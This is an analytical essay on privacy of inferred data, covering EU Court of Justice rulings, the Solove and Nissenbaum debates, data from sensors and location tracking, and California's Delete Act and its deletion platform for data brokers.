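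In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in case C-184/20, that publishing data which indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, including the name of his spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. The list in Article 9 does not include names, but a reader who sees a man's name beside his partner's can usually deduce his sexual orientation.

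In October 2024, the Court applied similar reasoning to shopping in case C-21/23. It held that online orders for medicines sold only through pharmacies are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and the buyer may want them for somebody else. It was therefore enough that the order probably revealed something about the buyer's health.

These rulings largely answer the objection that the Gaydar case raises to lists of sensitive data. A European company that used friendships to predict sexual orientation could hardly argue that it held only a list of friends. But if data become sensitive whenever they support a probable inference, someone has to decide how probable the inference must be. A partner's name reveals far more about sexual orientation than the share of gay men among a user's friends, and an order for medicine reveals more about health than the purchase of unscented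 lotion. The rulings also don't protect people in the Rural Everlasting group, because Article 9 doesn't list age, education or wealth. A European in that group would have to rely on the GDPR's general rules, including the right to object to direct marketing.

A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would have limited most of the extra protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. This would have undone much of the 2022 ruling, but the Commission dropped the change from the proposal it published in November 2025. The published text would instead add exceptions to Article 9, including one for sensitive data that remain in an AI system after its developer has tried to keep them out. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before the proposal can become law.

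### Solove's alternative and the 2025 reply

Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, would abandon lists of sensitive data. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2023), he argues that so much ordinary data can support sensitive inferences that the distinction between sensitive and other data no longer works. He also argues that the type of data is a poor guide to harm even without inference. A home address, for example, appears on few lists but can be more dangerous than a diagnosis if a stalker has it. He wants the law to regulate how organisations use data, in proportion to the harm or risk of harm.

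A harm standard suits the broker profile Rural Everlasting, because a regulator could ask whether companies charge the people in it more or sell them bad loans, and wouldn't need to decide whether being old and poor is a sensitive category. It is less suited to Gaydar, the class project in which Jernigan and Mistree predicted men's sexual orientation. A regulator might find it hard to identify any harm before someone leaked the results. Nissenbaum could call the prediction a presumptive violation at once, because the men had not told the students their orientation.

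Nissenbaum developed her argument about sensitive categories more fully in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, which she wrote with Severin Engelmann. By "privacy nihilism" they mean abandoning categories of data because AI can supposedly infer "everything from everything", and they cite Solove's article among the work that tends toward this position. The term fits Solove poorly, since he wants regulators to do more about harmful uses. Nissenbaum and Engelmann dispute how much AI can really infer, and they argue that even strong inferences are a reason to add new information types rather than discard the existing ones.

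For the first part, Engelmann and Nissenbaum introduce the term "conceptual overfitting". This happens when developers force a complicated concept to fit data that represent it poorly or are unrelated to it, usually because the data are easy to get. Their main example is a 2017 study that claimed to find markers of depression in the colours of people's photographs on social media. The researchers paid online workers to fill in a standard depression questionnaire and used the answers to classify each worker as depressed or healthy. They then trained a model to tell the two groups apart by the colours in the pictures the workers had posted.

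Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that a clinician treats such a questionnaire as one piece of evidence, alongside physical examinations, medical history and an interview. The model learned to match a questionnaire result, and nobody had explained why the colours of a photograph should be related to depression. A high accuracy score wouldn't fix this, because it would measure agreement with a label that was already too simple. They also ask how high a score must be before one can say a model works, and admit that they don't know.

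This is a good reason to doubt that photographs reveal depression, but it offers less protection to the people in them. An insurer who wants to avoid expensive customers doesn't need a diagnosis, and a modest correlation may be enough. Engelmann and Nissenbaum note that American insurers often set premiums partly by credit score, where the correlation itself justifies the price. Gaydar is also harder to dismiss than the photographs, because the men had stated their own orientation and gay men might, for obvious reasons, have more gay friends. Solove's second argument is unaffected, since it doesn't depend on what AI can infer.

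The second part of the reply is stronger. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that inference seriously weakens rules that depend on information type alone. Legislators can add a type of data to the protected list once its dangers become clear, as they did with the Social Security number, but new inferences will keep emerging faster than legislators can respond. Engelmann and Nissenbaum would therefore keep information types and regulate the other four parameters as well. Their model is HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which specifies who may receive which health information and what recipients may do with it.

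Under such a rule for friend lists, a social network could use them to decide whose posts to show but not to estimate anyone's sexual orientation, and it could not give them to an employer for that purpose. The regulator would not have to declare every friendship sensitive. The approach has less to start from with Rural Everlasting, because people have no established norms about a category they have never heard of. The evaluator would have to go straight to interests, values and purposes, and interests cover much of what Solove means by harm. Much work also remains beyond HIPAA, which binds healthcare providers, insurers and certain others but not data brokers in general.

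### Inferences from ordinary text

Engelmann and Nissenbaum's doubts are harder to sustain for language models than for the photographs. If someone writes that her tram was late and her lecture had already begun, a model that guesses her city or occupation is relying on what the words mean. The term "conceptual overfitting" describes that guess poorly, because it is much closer to what an attentive reader would do.

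Earlier work showed that models such as ChatGPT can infer personal attributes from text that looks innocuous. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) measure how well people anticipate these inferences. They asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short texts, say how much this worried them, and rewrite the texts to block the inference. The participants anticipated the inferences only slightly better than chance, and most of their rewrites failed.

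The experiment measured people's foresight, so it doesn't show how often a model would be right about a stranger's health or sexual orientation, and it doesn't refute Engelmann and Nissenbaum's doubts about "everything from everything". But it is a problem for any law that relies on explicit consent to protect sensitive data. A writer who can't tell that a paragraph reveals her religion has no reason to withhold it or refuse consent. A rule about what the recipient may do with the paragraph would protect her even if she never noticed what it revealed.

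## Clicks, motion sensors and location coordinates

Nissenbaum uses the term "data primitives" for signals that no one has yet interpreted, such as the electrical pulse from a mouse button, a motion sensor's reading or a pair of satellite coordinates. People can't read the signals that their phones or office thermostats record, as they could a paragraph they wrote. She considers data primitives a greater challenge to contextual integrity than Target's pregnancy score or a broker's profile, because people have no rules about who may have an electrical pulse, as they do for a pregnancy score.

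### From a mouse click to a risk score

Nissenbaum introduces the idea with a mark in wet sand. A walker sees that it is a footprint, probably a man's. A skilled tracker might see that he was limping, and someone who has heard about a prison escape might recognise the fugitive. Each observer infers more from the same mark because each brings more knowledge to it.

A mouse click acquires meaning in a similar way. When someone presses the button, the computer's operating system registers a pulse. Software interprets the pulse as a click, then places it in a browser and on a particular website. The click may be an order for a pair of shoes, or a search for syphilis on the medical site WebMD. A profiler can combine the order or the search with other data to predict what the person will buy, put her in a group such as Rural Everlasting, or give her an insurance risk score.

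Nissenbaum thinks the pulse is unlikely to engage a privacy norm, while the shoe order or the medical search probably does. So a norm first applies at around the level of the website, and earlier on some sites than on others, because just opening a page about syphilis reveals more than opening a shoe shop's home page. A rule about pulses would have to treat the shoe order and the medical search alike, since the pulse is the same in both cases.

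Norms can guide behaviour only because people understand the roles and information types they refer to. At the level of the pulse, one piece of hardware signals to another and neither has a social role, so an evaluator can't fill in most of the five parameters. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* accepts in a footnote that norms don't cover every possible flow, so it may be indeterminate whether some flows are appropriate.

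Nissenbaum once believed that evaluators could protect privacy well enough by waiting until somebody derived meaningful information from such data and then judging it case by case. By 2019 she considered this untenable because companies were deriving new information too fast for anyone to examine each case, and some of their decisions rested on practices that nobody could describe in ordinary terms.

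### Whether secrecy or consent would work better

Nissenbaum argues that theories defining privacy as secrecy or control only postpone the problem. They seem to avoid it because neither depends on what the data mean. A secrecy theory counts any pulse that leaves the computer as a loss of privacy, whatever it signifies, while under a control theory the user's agreement determines whether privacy is respected, for coordinates as well as diagnoses.

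Nobody defends an absolute right to withhold all data, so when secrecy conflicts with something else, such as security, its defender has to explain why these particular data deserve protection. To point to embarrassment, injustice, lost freedom or some other harm, she has to know what the data mean. Nissenbaum argues that a person who consents without understanding what she is agreeing to is picking an option rather than choosing, and this describes almost everyone who agrees to the collection of accelerometer readings.

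The argument about consent is convincing, especially since Wang and Feamster's participants did little better than chance at anticipating inferences even from plain text. The argument about secrecy is weaker, because a defender of secrecy could put the burden of explanation on the company. For example, a rule could forbid a device to keep any signal it doesn't need in order to work. An engineer who knows how a thermostat works could follow that rule without predicting what anyone might infer from the thermostat's readings. The rule would be crude and would block some useful research, but she could use it to decide what to do where contextual integrity gives no answer.

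### Two design problems

Nissenbaum finds the problem pressing because engineers have begun to ask for answers. Under privacy by design, which the GDPR requires in some form, they are supposed to build protections into a system from the start. One puzzled manufacturer of lighting and temperature controls for large buildings insisted that this was impossible for his product because its sensors recorded only temperature, light and motion.

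Those readings can reveal where people are, how many are in a room, and whether a moving body is human or animal. Anyone who also has a list of staff and their office numbers can infer more, such as when a particular employee arrives and leaves. Supporters and critics of "smart" electricity grids had already noticed that thermostat companies and utilities could learn a good deal about life inside a home.

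The designer can still use contextual integrity in this case, because she can foresee the higher-order data and describe where they would go. If the building's operator passed an employee's hours to her employer, an evaluator could compare that flow with the norms of the workplace. The designer might then have the sensors switch the lights without storing times, or keep the staff list out of the system.

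Nissenbaum's other case involves telemetry, the readings from a phone's own sensors. To predict whether users were impulsive, developers applied machine learning to data that included movement, light levels and how quickly someone responded to texts. Partway up the chain, the data also showed how late a person stayed awake. Nissenbaum calls impulsivity a personality disorder, though the definition she quotes describes a tendency to act with less forethought than most people of equal ability. She doesn't say how well the predictions worked. The doubts about conceptual overfitting in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* may apply to them, but an insurer might use the scores anyway.

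Most designers could work out that a motion sensor shows who is in a room, but few would guess that a gyroscope could reveal a personality trait. When the inference doesn't exist yet, a designer has no higher-order data to evaluate. She can't exclude every signal that might one day reveal something private, because almost any signal might. *Origin Privacy*, by Nissenbaum, Benthall and colleagues, mentions that buying chrome-skull car accessories predicts unpaid credit card bills. It concludes that a ban on sharing whatever could reveal a private fact would be unworkable, since sharing any data might break it. But if the designer allows every signal that looks harmless today, she risks another delay like the one over the Social Security number.

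### What people mean by location

Location is a useful test because regulators and designers already agree that it needs protection. Phones ask for permission before an app uses it, and Nissenbaum sees a growing sense of when an app should have it. A map needs to know where the user is, for example, but a torch doesn't. But the phone's software represents location as coordinates, while the user thinks of being at home, at work or in a hospital. If she refuses permission, a company can comply by not recording her coordinates and still find out that she is in a hospital.

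Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, describe several ways to learn much the same thing from other data when a user has refused to share their location. Google admitted in 2017 that it had located phone users from nearby mobile masts while their location setting was off. Some companies collect the name of the Wi-Fi router, which can place a phone in a particular building. Researchers have inferred people's routes from the gyroscope, accelerometer and magnetometer, which an app could read without permission.

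Martin and Nissenbaum also ran surveys to find out what people object to about tracking. Respondents read vignettes in which someone acquired location data, and rated each on a slider from −100 ("Definitely Not OK") to +100 ("Definitely OK"). In a pilot with 1,200 online workers, ratings did not differ significantly between vignettes that mentioned "GPS" and those that mentioned "location". Replacing the coordinates with a street address or just a city raised the rating by only six to eight points.

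A follow-up study with about 300 online workers tested the effect of naming a place. In one version, for example, the FBI acquired location data from a mobile phone's signal. In the other, it also used the data to figure out whether a person was at a specific place, such as a liquor store.

| What the vignette mentioned | Average rating without a place | Average rating with a place |
|---|---|---|
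| FBI as recipient | +30 | +12 |
| City emergency service as recipient | +38 | +14 |
| Mapping app as source | +25 | −7 |
| Social media as source | +17 | −4 |
| Phone signal as source | +8 | −4 |

These results support Nissenbaum's claim that people judge location tracking more readily when they know which places it reveals. She had earlier cited her 2016 survey with Martin for this claim. But the longer vignettes added both the name of a place and somebody trying to find out whether a person was there, so some of the drop may be a reaction to that purpose.

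In the main study, about 1,500 people from a nationally representative American panel each took one of three surveys. The basic survey varied the recipient, the source and the place. The second added how long the tracking lasted, and the third also added an inference, such as whether someone at a liquor store had a drinking problem. The average rating fell from −29 in the basic survey to −36 in the second and −46 in the third. The FBI's rating dropped from about zero to −36, while ratings stayed near −47 for a commercial service such as Yelp and near −50 for data brokers across all three surveys.

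The length of tracking mattered much less to respondents when the vignette stated an inference. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that people who worry about long tracking are really worried about what others could infer from it. That is plausible, although a respondent who has just read about a drinking problem may simply pay less attention to the number of months.

One of their results fits poorly with lists of sensitive data. In all three surveys, respondents rated tracking someone to a medical clinic about the same as tracking someone to a restaurant, but rated tracking someone to a voting site clearly lower.

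### Rules about where data came from

The "origin" project that Nissenbaum mentioned in 2019 offered designers a different kind of rule, which restricts data by where they came from instead of what they are about. Some laws already contain such rules. Benthall (2018), in *Context, Causality, and Information Flow*, gives the example of psychotherapy notes, which HIPAA defines as notes that a mental health professional makes about a counselling session and keeps apart from the rest of the patient's record. In the smart building, such a rule could restrict motion readings to the lighting controller. An engineer could enforce it without knowing what anyone might infer from the readings.

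Benthall's dissertation, which includes work with Tschantz and Datta, turns this idea into a mathematical model. The model distinguishes between the chain of causes that carries a reading from a sensor to a server and the regular association between events that lets someone infer one from another. People tend to confuse the two when they talk about information flow. Benthall uses the model to reproduce the known result that a designer generally can't guarantee that a statistical database will reveal nothing sensitive, because a recipient may have other knowledge that completes the inference. In the building, the staff list could be that other knowledge.

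Rules based on the origin of data would work poorly for location. A rule about data from the GPS receiver would not cover phone masts or Wi-Fi router names, and companies could use those instead. Deciding which origins to restrict also requires some idea of what the data could reveal. Origin therefore seems more useful as a supplement to information type, as Nissenbaum described it in 2019, than as a replacement. Nissenbaum and colleagues present it as something closer to a replacement in their abstract.

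Members of the project later tried other ways to connect norms with computer systems. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2019) report adding a layer of interpretation between a system's states and the norms, so that their model could allow for disagreement about what state a system is in. They also found it hard to say precisely what a norm is.

Origin has not become a standard sixth parameter. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, start from the original five and add a "transmission property", which describes what an algorithm does to the data. For example, a census agency might add random noise to its statistics to limit what they reveal about any one person. This extends the theory to results computed from many people's data, but it doesn't help a designer work out what a gyroscope reading might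 mean.

*What's Privacy Good for?* proposes starting from harm, partly because contextual integrity leaves out fine-grained data such as browsing behaviour. Browsing is a poor example, since a visit to a page about syphilis is already meaningful, but the objection is sound for pulse and gyroscope readings. The paper describes a survey in which 400 students considered 14 possible harms from AI systems that infer personal traits to predict who will drop out of a course or be the best job candidate. The students expected the use of demographic and personality data to lead to stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but they were much less inclined to see such data as inherently private.

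That is a good reason to study harms as well as norms. But the survey told the students what kind of data the system would use and for what decision. A designer who doesn't know what people will infer from a sensor's data would find listing the harms as hard as finding the norms.

### Nissenbaum's principles and California's law

Nissenbaum says she has no clear set of recommendations for solving the designer's problem, partly because she thinks there is still too much to learn about industry practice, technology and politics. She offers some general principles instead, beginning with her thesis that norms don't stay constant up and down the chain.

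Her principle of transparency is "no unpleasant surprises". If a company turns GPS traces into a person's home address, it should open the practice to inspection, especially when different norms govern the two kinds of data. She leaves open what inspection would involve. Accountability would require companies to explain outcomes in terms people can understand and act on. They would also have to answer for inferences that defy norms, single people out thoughtlessly or endanger social values, as voter targeting may endanger democracy.

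Her last principle puts the burden of proof on companies, with good reason. Most people can't anticipate what their data will reveal, but companies that make money from such inferences have a fairly good idea. She adds that it isn't enough to hold companies responsible only for harm they intend.

The California Consumer Privacy Act meets some of these principles. It covers information that a company could reasonably link to a particular person or household, so a raw signal can count as personal information before anyone knows what it means. It also covers inferences that a company draws from personal information to build a profile. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who ask what a company holds about them are entitled to see these inferences, including those the company generated itself. Transparency is still incomplete, because the company can protect its method as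 a trade secret. A customer might see that a shop had labelled her pregnant without learning which purchases led to the label.

A separate law, the Delete Act, covers data brokers. In January 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, opened a website where residents can use a single request to tell all registered brokers to delete their data. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports more than 300,000 sign-ups by June. Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect the requests at least every 45 days and delete any matching data. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*, a guide to the system, lists inferences about people's income, religion and politics alongside location data, and notes that brokers may keep information the government makes public.

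A right to deletion would help the widow in the Rural Everlasting group more than a right to correct errors, because she wouldn't have to show that the label is false. Deletion is less certain to remove raw data than the label. Brokers compare encrypted versions of the details a person enters with their own records, and CalPrivacy advises in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) that adding a phone's advertising ID can improve the match. If a broker keeps a location trail under that ID with no name attached, a request that leaves out the ID might not delete the trail.

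The law does less for accountability. According to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform Update* (2026), brokers must undergo an audit every three years, but only from January 2028. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* names failure to register as one focus of enforcement so far. An agency can check whether a broker has registered and deleted data without examining whether the broker's inferences hurt anyone.

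California departs furthest from Nissenbaum on the burden of proof. A broker doesn't have to show that its profiles are harmless, and it can generally keep selling them until the person profiled asks it to stop. By June, fewer than 1% of Californians had signed up to make that request. The deletion system also covers only businesses that sell information people didn't give them directly. It would not cover Target's scores for its own customers, or a maker of building controls that didn't share its motion readings.
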